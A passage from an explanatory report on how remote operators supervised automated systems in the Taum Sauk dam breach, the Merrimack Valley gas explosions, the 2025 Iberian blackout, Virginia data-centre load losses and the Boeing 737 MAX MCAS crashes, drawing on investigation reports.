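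AmerenUE could have seen the size of the error in its own data. The tunnel between the reservoir and the power plant had a separate pressure gauge, which gave a usable water level when the pumps and turbines were off. In early 2005 the gauge had agreed closely with the reservoir sensors. At 05:50 on 13 December, almost a day before the dam broke, it indicated 1,595.9 feet while the reservoir sensors indicated 1,591.7. The gauge was less precise than the sensors, but a difference of more than four feet was a strong sign that something was wrong.

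### What the remote operator could see on 14 December

The pumps started late on the evening of 13 December. Soon after the second one came on, the displayed level stopped rising for about 12 minutes, although two pumps should have raised it by two feet in that time. Hendron and colleagues concluded that the sensors had been moving upward about as fast as the water. They considered this shift the main reason the automatic stop failed that night, because the display had reached similar levels earlier in December without an overflow. The error therefore varied, and they suggested that water flowing out during generation may have partly straightened the pipes again.

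The operators could see the level as a number and as a graph over time. They could also call up the individual sensor readings, but these would have agreed fairly well with each other. When the panel interviewed operators at Osage and St. Louis, all but one said they had never seen anything unusual on the graphs. The other remembered the displayed level freezing once or twice and coming back after a reset. In hindsight, the graphs had been getting more erratic since August, but a flat stretch of 12 minutes is easy to miss in a night of pumping.

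At 04:39 the controller stopped the first pump. The panel estimated that the water reached the lowest point of the wall at about 05:07. At 05:15 the Osage operator stopped the last pump by hand, when the display read 1,593.7 feet. St. Louis had asked for it to stop just short of the automatic limit. The true level was probably between 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet, and the dam began to break at about the same time.

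The operator knew they had the authority to stop the pumps and did so a few minutes before the automation would have. They had hours to act but were supervising in name only, because they lacked one thing, an accurate water level reading.

The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes through a gap 720 feet wide at the top. The water ran through a state park and a campground into the plant's lower reservoir. By 05:25 the displayed level had fallen by about 45 feet while the pumps and turbines were off. At 05:38 the operator logged this and several other readings as abnormal, and two minutes later told the plant's superintendent. At 05:41 the county's emergency dispatcher received a call about water on a highway. The superintendent received confirmation of the breach at around 06:00.

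A better-designed dam could have prevented the breach despite the bad data. Hendron and colleagues also listed the lack of a spillway among the primary causes, since one large enough for both pumps would have carried the extra water away. The rock in the dam contained so much sand and fine material that it eroded easily. Operators at Cabin Creek, a similar plant in Colorado, had once pumped water over their dam too, but that dam, built with cleaner, compacted rock and a gentler slope, survived.

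### Gas regulators that sensed pressure in an abandoned pipe

The gas network in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, three communities in the Merrimack Valley, dated from the early 1900s. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource, supplied it through 14 regulator stations, which reduced the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5 psi. Buildings in this older design did not have their own regulators, as they would in a high-pressure network. The pressure in the street was therefore also the pressure in people's stoves and boilers, so a fault at one station could affect every customer.

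The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) that each station had two regulators in series. The first controlled the pressure and the second was a backup. A small tube called a sensing line connected each regulator to the main, the pipe under the street. If the pressure in the tube fell, the regulator opened further and let more gas into the main until the rising pressure made it close again.

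Columbia Gas was replacing its cast-iron mains with plastic ones. On South Union Street in Lawrence, the old and new mains had run side by side since 2016. They were connected, so sensing lines on the old main still gave the right pressure. Shortly before 16:00 on 13 September 2018, a construction crew closed the valves between the two mains and cut the old one off.

The sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station, half a mile to the south, still ran to the old main. As the pressure in that pipe fell, both regulators opened to raise it. But the gas they let through went into the new main, where they couldn't sense it, so they kept opening until high-pressure gas was flowing freely into the low-pressure network.

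Crew members said a fitting blew off the new main within minutes and they soon saw smoke in several directions. They had followed their instructions, and the regulators showed no faults in later tests. The instructions resembled those for 12 earlier connections on the project, but this was the first to involve abandoning the old main.

An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Twenty-two people, including three firefighters, went to hospital, and seven more firefighters had minor injuries. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. Authorities asked more than 50,000 people to leave, and Columbia Gas shut off gas to 10,894 customers. Most customers in the affected area had gas again by 16 December, three months later.

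### Alarms in Ohio, valves in Massachusetts

NiSource monitored the network from Columbus, Ohio. The times below come from the NTSB.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:57 | The system in Columbus records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 16:04 | First high-pressure alarm, from South Lawrence |
| 16:05 | Second high-pressure alarm, from Andover |
| 16:06 | The controller in Columbus phones the on-call technician in Massachusetts |
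| 16:08 | An alarm shows that the pressure in Andover has reached the maximum allowed |
| 16:11 | The Lawrence fire department learns of the emergency |
| 16:16 | The on-call technician reports smoke and explosions |
| 16:30 | A technician finds the fault at Winthrop Avenue and shuts off the station |
| 19:24 | Crews have closed all the valves needed to shut down the network |
| 06:27 (next day) | All 14 stations are confirmed shut |

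The controller in Columbus acknowledged the alarms and called for help within two minutes of the first one. The controller could do little else from there, because the SCADA system only displayed pressures and could not operate the valves or regulators. No regulation required remote control.

The alarms also did not identify the faulty station, so technicians had to check the stations in person. The technician at Winthrop Avenue recognised the problem from the loud noise of the gas. He turned down both regulators and isolated them, and the noise began to fade.

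This cut off the source 26 minutes after the first alarm, but the emergency continued. The manager Columbia Gas put in charge of its response needed a police escort to get through traffic. At 17:19 he and a pipefitter measured 2.5 psi at a nearby house, about five times the normal pressure, and he recommended shutting down the whole network. He then had to ask the engineering department which valves to close, and to send a crew to each station. The crews finished closing the valves at 19:24, three hours and twenty minutes after the first alarm.

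### Why a second device gave so little protection

Both companies had installed redundant equipment, and in both accidents a single cause defeated it. Engineers call this a common mode failure. Suppose each of two regulators has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in a million. If there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a single event that disables both, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

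Federal rules required companies to design stations so that one incident, such as an explosion or a vehicle crash, could not disable both regulators. The Winthrop Avenue station complied, but the examples in the rules were of physical damage. The single incident at Winthrop Avenue was the loss of the old main, and nothing at the station was damaged.

NiSource had already warned in a 2015 notice that a regulator would open if anything cut off its sensing line, and that the result could be catastrophic. The notice required crews to consult the company's regulator specialists about digging within 25 feet of a station, but the crew on South Union Street was working more than 2,000 feet away. The NTSB had also investigated a nearly identical accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, when a gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main that contained the sensing lines.

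Some employees knew that the lines at Winthrop Avenue had to move. A construction manager mentioned it in an e-mail to the regulator department in 2016, but the recipient later left the company. Work then stopped for more than a year because of city paving restrictions, and most of the project staff changed. NiSource cited this delay as a contributing factor. The NTSB rejected that explanation because the work plan had never included moving the lines, so the same accident would have happened two years earlier if the work had gone ahead then. The regulator department might have noticed the omission, but it was not required to sign project reviews and signed none of them.

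At Taum Sauk, too, people near the equipment knew about a hazard that the remote screens did not show. Both companies later faced penalties.

### What would have helped each supervisor?

The Taum Sauk operator needed one reliable warning. At their original heights, the probes would have stopped the last pump with the water almost nine inches below the lowest point of the wall, even with the 60-second delay, because the water was rising less than an inch per minute. RIZZO agreed that the probes at those heights would probably have prevented the disaster. Regular visits to look at the water, or a daily comparison with the tunnel gauge, would also have given the operator a chance to catch the problem. Without such checks, operators can misunderstand what is happening for a long time. In 2010, staff at the pipeline company Enbridge kept pumping oil into a ruptured pipe in Michigan for 17 hours,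 until a local utility worker found the oil, according to the NTSB's Merrimack report.

A valve at each station that the controller in Columbus could close remotely would have saved much of the 26 minutes between the first alarm and the closure of the Winthrop Avenue station. It probably would not have prevented all the fires, because Lawrence's fire department was already responding seven minutes after that alarm. The controller would also have had to decide whether two pressure alarms justified cutting off gas to thousands of homes, without knowing which station was at fault.

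A failure this fast is closer to the kind that Bainbridge wanted handled automatically. The NTSB said that relief valves and temporary slam-shut valves were suitable precautions during construction, and it asked the federal pipeline regulator to require protection that no single error could defeat. It also suggested posting people at critical points, ready to close valves by hand.

A current and a former employee told investigators that regulator technicians had sometimes helped in this way. NiSource denied ever having such a policy and supplied sworn statements from 18 employees. The NTSB found no documents that could resolve the dispute. A technician posted at Winthrop Avenue that afternoon could have heard the gas rushing through and shut the station before the first alarm reached Ohio. The controller in Columbus had an accurate warning but could only pass it on by telephone.

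## Who decided when a grid collapsed in seconds?

On 28 April 2025 the operators of Spain's electricity grid had equipment that could lower the voltage, but almost no time to switch it on. They had less time than the gas controller in Columbus, who had minutes to act but no valve to close. At 12:32:57 a protection relay disconnected a group of power plants near Granada. Twenty-two seconds later Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid, and within seconds both countries' grids had collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain.

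ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel called it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, according to ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). It found a combination of causes and no single root cause. The automation was conventional, mostly relays and plant controllers that followed fixed rules.

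### Two oscillations and the side effects of damping them

Spain had plenty of solar power that morning and was exporting about 5 gigawatts. Voltages on its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid had varied more than usual since about 09:00, and the swings became significant at 10:30. Overvoltage protection disconnected some customers at around that time, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute. Two Spanish generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, which draws on the panel's earlier factual report and on data the companies supplied.

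Generators across continental Europe turn in step. During an oscillation, power and voltage swing back and forth regularly, and generators can lose step if the swings grow. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, describes two oscillations in the half hour before the collapse. From 12:03 to 12:08, power swung mainly within Iberia, about once every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this to a converter (the electronics that link a plant to the grid) in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, whole regions of the European grid swung against each other, about once every five seconds.

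Under an agreed protocol, operators in Spain and France cut exports from Spain, reconnected transmission lines and changed the control mode of a direct-current link between the two countries. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose.

A high-voltage line produces reactive power whenever it is live and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter while production stays about the same. Cutting exports reduced the current on some lines, and every reconnected line added its own production. The surplus reactive power raised the voltage.

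The voltage had also dipped at times during the oscillations, so operators disconnected some of their shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. By 12:32 the grid looked calm, with voltages below 420 kV, but some of the equipment for holding them down was out of service.

The panel considered the countermeasures successful against the oscillations. EPRI was less convinced. It estimated that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and argued that the operators had treated only the symptoms, since the oscillations kept returning. A protocol written for natural oscillations may not work on one sustained by a faulty converter, because the converter has to be found and disconnected. EPRI and the panel agree that the countermeasures raised the voltage.

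### Why losing generators raised the voltage

At 12:32:00, voltages began to rise at many points on the Spanish grid. Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). EPRI noted that some renewable plants cut their output quickly when the market price turned negative, and that Spain had no general limit on how fast they could do so.

When generators produce less, the usual worry is a shortage of power. The danger here came from reactive power. Most large renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power (Q) always stayed in the same ratio to their active power (P):

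Q = P tan φ

At a power factor (cos φ) of 0.98, tan φ is about 0.203, so plants producing 500 MW absorb 500 × 0.203, or about 102 Mvar. The grid loses that absorption if the plants disconnect, or if larger plants stay connected but cut their output by 500 MW, as happened before the first trip. Albustami and Taha (2025) also calculate about 100 Mvar in *The Iberian Blackout*. This is the top of the range, because EPRI put the plants' power factors between 0.98 and 1, and a plant with a power factor of 1 absorbs nothing.

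A plant that controls voltage absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises, whatever its active output. The Spanish plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties absorption to active output instead of voltage. When they cut their output, they absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more.

Smaller changes made things worse. Another 208 MW of distributed wind and solar power ramped down or disconnected. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off when the voltage got too high.

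At 12:32:57 the relay near Granada disconnected a transformer carrying 355 MW from several plants. Just before the trip, the grid was losing 165 Mvar of reactive power there, according to Albustami and Taha. That is more than twice what plants producing 355 MW would absorb at a power factor of 0.98. Absorption by transformers and local lines may account for some of the difference.

Nineteen seconds later, at 12:33:16, 727 MW tripped near Badajoz. At 12:33:17, another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and by 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. The direct-current link to France lasted until 12:33:24. It was still in constant-power mode, the setting operators use during oscillations, and kept transferring power as the grid collapsed.

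In a simplified example of how one trip leads to the next, the voltage starts at 430 kV and rises by 1 kV for every 50 Mvar of lost absorption. Three plants have relays that trip at 432, 434 and 438 kV.

| Event | Absorption lost (Mvar) | Voltage afterwards (kV) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar plants reduce output | 100 | 432 |
| Plant A trips at 432 kV | 150 | 435 |
| Plant B trips at 434 kV | 200 | 439 |
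| Plant C trips at 438 kV | 250 | 444 |

The figures are illustrative, and a real grid does not respond so evenly. But once the solar plants reduce their output, the cascade needs no other failure, because each plant that disconnects to protect itself pushes the voltage past the next plant's limit. A 100-Mvar reactor, connected in time to offset the fall in solar output, would have kept the voltage at 430 kV. After plant C has tripped, returning to 430 kV would take 700 Mvar. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the real cascade.

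### Why load shedding could not stop it

Spain and Portugal had automatic load shedding that starts when the grid's frequency falls below set limits. Frequency falls when customers use more power than generators supply, so cutting demand restores the balance. In Ohio in 2003, cutting demand would also have raised voltages that were too low. But the voltage in Spain was already too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further, because their equipment absorbs reactive power and the current it draws makes the lines absorb more.

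The load shedding also came too late. The devices respond to falling frequency, which did not start to collapse until about 12:33:19, after all three large trips. They then worked as designed, but EPRI thought they might have made the overvoltage worse. Load shedding can also disconnect customers' rooftop solar panels, which removes generation that the grid needs.

More inertia would not have prevented the collapse either. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed, which slows a fall in frequency. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal lost synchronism even with more inertia.

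### Reactors that needed someone to switch them

The grid needed to absorb more reactive power, and Spain had unused shunt reactors that could do this. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 per cent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had been connecting reactors until then, which had helped to steady the voltage. They could not connect the rest in time because they had to decide on each switching action and carry it out by hand.

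*The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) compares the response times of different voltage controls with the delays of the relays that disconnect plants. These figures are assumptions for simulations, not measurements from Spain.

| Equipment | Time before it begins to act |
|---|---|
| STATCOM (an electronic device that absorbs or supplies reactive power) | 0.02 seconds |
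| New voltage target for a conventional generator | 0.05 seconds |
| New reactive power target for a plant | 0.1 seconds |
| Electronically controlled reactor | 0.15 seconds |
| Overvoltage relay | 0 to 1 second |
| Manually switched reactor | 30 seconds |

Thirty seconds is longer than the 22 seconds between the Granada trip and the start of the loss of synchronism. According to the final report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds to voltage automatically could have helped by then.

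The voltage started to rise 57 seconds before the Granada trip, so an operator who acted at once might have connected a reactor before the first plant was lost. But the operator would have had to recognise immediately that this rise was different from the others that morning. Operators had disconnected reactors only minutes earlier because voltages were low, and reconnecting them all would have left less margin against another dip.

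Automatic switching avoids this delay. EPRI reported that the French grid operator uses it on about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, and the automatic switching of 35 devices in quick succession helped prevent a collapse. Central and southern Spain had no large STATCOMs or similar equipment on the transmission grid, so conventional generators were the only source of fast voltage control there.

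Spanish operators had more time to act earlier in the day. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mostly of reactors and lines. It also reviewed recordings of calls between the grid's operators and a local network company, in which the operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling generators in the south. They said the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, made it harder to bring in more. The recordings do not show whether they considered going outside that order, or believed they were allowed to. EPRI suggested that hydroelectric plants, which start quickly, might have helped. Although Endesa supplied the recordings, they are evidence that the operators understood part of the danger while there was time to act.

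### Relay settings chosen years earlier

An overvoltage relay disconnects a plant from the grid when the voltage reaches a set limit, usually after a time delay. If the voltage drops far enough during the delay, the relay resets its timer and the plant stays connected. Engineers choose the limit and the delay when they install or adjust the relay, so they decide in advance under what conditions the plant will disconnect.

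Near Granada the 400-kV grid was at 417.9 kV when the relay tripped, below the 420 kV that most of Europe uses as its upper limit and well below the 435 kV that Spain allowed. But the relay was measuring the voltage on the transformer's 220-kV side. Transformers have adjustable taps that keep this second voltage steady, but the taps take time to move. EPRI found that the voltage on the 400-kV side had in places risen by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, which may have been too fast for the taps to keep up.

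Suppose a transformer's taps are set so that 403 kV on one side gives 237 kV on the other. If the higher voltage rises to 418 kV before the taps move, the lower rises in proportion to about 246 kV. A relay on the lower-voltage side with a limit of 245 kV would start its timer, although an operator watching the 400-kV grid would see an acceptable reading.

Many other plants disconnected sooner than they should have. Some relays had lower voltage limits than the rules required, and some tripped instantly, without allowing time for a brief spike to pass. Even relays that complied left very little margin, because Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV and plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service.

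The length of a relay's delay can determine whether a plant stays connected. Albustami and colleagues simulated disturbances on four model grids and found 549 combinations of a relay and an event in which the voltage would exceed the relay's limit. In 255 of them, a one-second delay was long enough for the voltage to fall back by itself. With delays of 0.02 seconds or less, each grid had between 6 and 15 cases that no control acting after the event could correct. In one simulation, a relay with a 0.16-second delay disconnected a plant, and nine others followed. When plants absorbed an extra 48 Mvar, the voltage dropped enough to reset the relay 0.028 seconds before it would have tripped, and no plant was lost.

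The researchers deliberately gave their grids small voltage margins, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such cascades would happen. But they show that a fraction of a second in a relay's settings can determine whether other equipment has time to help. The drawback of a longer delay is that the plant's own equipment must withstand the high voltage for longer.

National rules were another reason operators had too few fast controls long before the voltage began to rise. Digital Substation, a trade publication, traced the Spanish voltage limits to a procedure from 1998. A reform that would let wind and solar plants control voltage had been pending since 2021, according to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank.

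By the working test, operators were supervising in name only from the Granada trip onwards, because there was no time for manual action. Even before the trip, they could not see the voltages at many of the relays and could see little of the rooftop solar. They also had no real-time display of the difference between the reactive power that generators were supposed to provide and what they delivered, as pv magazine reported. Standard control-room tools also do not account for plants' relay settings, so operators could not easily have known which plant would disconnect next.

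### What the grid operator, the generators and the government argued

Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, blamed much of the collapse on equipment it did not control. It described voltage variations earlier that day as normal for the Spanish grid. In its view, transformer owners should have adjusted their taps, and conventional generators should have corrected the voltage. It also complained of incorrect disconnections in the networks that link plants to the transmission grid. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing after the final report.

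The panel's findings support part of this defence. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75 per cent of the time, and many plants had unsuitable protection settings. But Red Eléctrica was responsible for ensuring that enough voltage control was available, and EPRI noted that fewer plants were scheduled to provide it that day than on any earlier day of 2025. One plant had dropped out the night before and nobody had replaced it.

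Generators funded EPRI's review, and as one might expect, it emphasises weak voltage control across the grid and the operators' many manual actions. It also questions whether the panel's reactive power targets allowed for the limits of individual plants, particularly nuclear ones. These are reasonable questions, but EPRI reviewed material that came out before the final report. Owners of wind and solar plants had a simpler defence, since Spanish rules did not let them provide dynamic voltage control.

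The Spanish government blamed both Red Eléctrica and conventional power plants. Its committee reported in June 2025 that Red Eléctrica's measures against the oscillations had raised the voltage, as Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* recounts. According to Agora Energiewende, the government also found that only ten conventional plants were scheduled to control voltage, and that several of them responded inadequately although they were paid for the service. The government rejected claims that reliance on renewable energy had exposed the grid to a blackout, as Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews.

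The Granada trip shows why the dispute is hard to settle, because both sides can be right. Red Eléctrica can point out that the voltage on its own grid was within limits. The generators can reply that the voltage was rising too fast for their transformers to adjust, and that better voltage control might have prevented this rise. The panel did not assign liability, but the root causes it identified include the behaviour of conventional generators, the fixed power factor of renewable plants, the manual reactors and the protection settings. The evidence therefore does not support blaming only solar power or only the control room.

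### Data centres that disconnected themselves

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kV line in Virginia from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Relays correctly disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Unexpectedly, equipment owned by customers also disconnected. These customers were data centres, buildings that house large numbers of computers, and they stopped drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid.

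NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, traces most of the loss to two automatic schemes that interacted badly. In the first, equipment at both ends of the power line reconnected it after a short circuit to test whether the fault had cleared, as many do by themselves. This fault had not cleared, and the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

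The second scheme was inside the data centres, which have batteries and backup generators to keep their computers running when the grid voltage drops. In some of them, a controller counts the voltage drops. After a set number within a set time, typically three in a minute, it moves the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. In July 2024 the third drop came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

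Each scheme made sense by itself. Reconnecting a line restores service quickly after a brief fault, and repeated dips are a fair sign that a data centre should stop relying on the grid. But the grid's operators had not expected so much demand to disappear at once, and no utility equipment had disconnected it.

As in Spain, the loss raised the voltage, here to 7 per cent above normal. Operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which supply reactive power. They had effective control of the voltage because it settled at a level that left them time to respond, but they could not restore the lost demand, which only the data centres could bring back.

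A larger event followed in February 2025, when about 1,500 MW dropped off the grid in the same area, according to the regional grid operator PJM. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports a figure of 1,800 MW from NERC's chief engineer. After another fault on 22 July 2026, which relays cleared correctly, about 3,800 MW moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM had seen.

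The preliminary findings from July 2026 include signs of a cascade. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), PJM attributes part of the loss to the high voltage that the first data centres caused by leaving the grid. The local utility, Dominion, recorded about 2,970 MW of lost demand at 07:56:33 and another 1,099 MW at 07:57:40. Its engineers noted that the data centres had left while the line was repeatedly reconnecting, so the voltage dips may also have contributed to the second loss.

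This time the sequence stopped. Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically because of the high voltage, and operators helped to lower it. The first shunt reactor came into service at 07:59:05, about two and a half minutes after the first loss and 85 seconds after the second. The owners of the data centres reconnected them to the grid within 30 minutes.

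## Could pilots overrule flight-control software that acted on a false reading?

On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, software pushed the nose down in response to a danger that did not exist, unlike the relays in Spain, which disconnected power plants because the voltage had passed their limits. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

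The software was conventional and followed fixed rules. In principle, the pilots could overrule it by reversing its commands with a thumb switch or disabling it with a pair of switches beside the throttles. A different crew had done both on the same Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed.

### How MCAS moved the tail

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing's tests showed that they would change how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when it received a high angle-of-attack reading. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on Lion Air 610, Boeing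 also needed the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves a hinged flap on the stabilizer called the elevator. To avoid holding the column for minutes at a time, they trim the plane, which means tilting the whole stabilizer until the column needs no force. An electric motor tilts it when a pilot presses a switch on the control wheel. A scale in the cockpit shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree. At about 4 units it is level with the fuselage, and at 0 it is as far nose-down as it goes.

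On the aircraft that crashed, MCAS worked like this:

1. With the autopilot off and the wing flaps up, a flight control computer read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. The computers took turns, so the sensor in use changed from flight to flight.
2. If the reading was above a threshold, the motor tilted the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees. It moved about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took a little over nine seconds.
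3. If a pilot pressed the trim switch, the command stopped and the stabilizer moved back.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the reading was still high.

In a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would return the stabilizer to its previous position. But a broken sensor keeps reading high, so MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly until the flight ended.

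From its level position, the stabilizer could move another 4.2 degrees nose-down. One full MCAS command moved it 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the end of its travel, as KNKT also concluded. Boeing's original design limited each command to 0.6 degrees, and reaching the end would have taken seven commands. Boeing raised the limit in 2016 after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabilizer further at low speeds.

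The limit applied to each MCAS activation, with no limit on the total. Each time the pilot used the trim switch, MCAS was reset for another activation. A pilot who never touched the switch would have faced only one command. Trimming for a second or two reset the system but reversed little of the command. In one stretch of the Lion Air recording, the captain trimmed for eight seconds and moved the stabilizer 1.6 units, or 0.2 per second. At that rate, a pilot needs over twelve seconds to reverse a full command.

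Boeing had removed another defence. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any electric trim that was pushing the nose down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this interruption whenever MCAS was active.

### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

The left sensor on Lion Air 610 read 21 degrees higher than the right one. From liftoff, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, which no longer matched the first officer's.

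MCAS first activated at 06:22:33 local time, as the flaps finished retracting. It ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain had the flaps lowered again. This kept MCAS from activating, because it works only with the flaps up, but neither pilot knew that MCAS existed. They flew with the flaps out for more than two and a half minutes. Then the flaps came up again, and the cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of why.

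According to KNKT's timeline, MCAS activated 21 times in about the next five minutes. The crew, mostly the captain, trimmed back each time and kept the stabilizer at around 5 units. The captain kept control of the aircraft but had little attention left for finding out what was wrong with it.

The first officer had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, although the handbook's cover lists it, and he was still reading it minutes later. The checklist could not have led him to MCAS. One step requires pilots to compare their airspeeds once the aircraft is in trim and stable, and MCAS kept it from being either. The speeds also differed by only about 15 knots, and the checklist treats a reading as unreliable when the difference is more than 20. Air traffic controllers added to the crew's workload by giving them eight heading changes. The crew had reported a flight control problem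 but never declared an emergency.

At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not mention that he had been trimming almost continuously.

| Local time | What moved the stabilizer | Position afterwards (units) | First officer's pull (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | Automatic nose-down trim, 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) | |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 | |
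| 06:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 | 65 |
| 06:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 |
| 06:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 |

The automatic commands in the table lasted 23 seconds in total. The first officer trimmed against them for eight seconds, and for another two just afterwards. He pulled hard the whole time, eventually with a force of 103 pounds (46 kilograms), but the elevator could no longer counteract the stabilizer. The recording ended at 06:31:54.

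KNKT criticised both pilots. The first officer's training records contained repeated remarks about his aircraft handling, and the captain had not told him what control inputs were needed. These criticisms are fair, but a design that depends on one pilot telling the other about his trim inputs leaves little margin for error.

The crew of the previous night's flight had the same sensor and warnings. Their first officer found the column "too heavy to hold back", according to Reuters' *Regulators knew before crashes that 737 MAX trim control was confusing*. After the software had activated 12 times, the captain used the two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, according to the NTSB. He disconnected it again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

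The crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find this solution, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The captain's logbook entry listed only three warnings and left out the stick shaker, the runaway trim and the use of the cutout switches. Someone returned the switches to normal after landing, so the next crew had no sign that anyone had used them.

### What Boeing expected pilots to do

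Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out, arguing that it worked in the background, that pilots were unlikely to encounter it in normal flying, and that they already knew how to respond to a malfunction. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the proposal.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning beside them and respond within three seconds. They would pull on the column, then trim until they no longer had to pull. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and follow a memorised procedure that ends with flipping the cutout switches.

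The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation. But he didn't use the trim switch until MCAS had finished its ten-second command, and in the second activation he used it after about eight seconds. KNKT thought this was understandable, because the pilots were responding to a heavy column and did not know that anything was driving the stabilizer. MCAS also didn't look like the runaway stabilizer described in the procedure, which moves continuously. This stabilizer stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and stayed still for five seconds. The noise of the stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel.

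Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but without the failure that would cause the problem. Its engineers moved the stabilizer directly, so the test pilots faced no stick shaker or conflicting airspeeds. Boeing also did not simulate the larger 2.5-degree movement at low speed. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim fully each time.

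The Lion Air crew did not get the one message that would have pointed to the sensor. An "AOA DISAGREE" alert was supposed to appear on every MAX when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Because of a software mistake, it worked only with an optional display that about 20 per cent of airlines had bought, and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. The alert would have given the crew no instructions about MCAS. KNKT argued that it would have helped mechanics more, because the previous crew would probably have reported it and the mechanics would then have tested the sensor.

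These assumptions determined how much protection MCAS received. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that increase the crew's workload but leave them able to cope. Such failures are allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The next category, "hazardous", allows one in 10 million flight hours. It generally calls for comparing two sensors and requires a fault tree, an analysis that traces how combinations of failures could lead to the event. A lower estimate of the pilots' reliability would have moved MCAS into this category.

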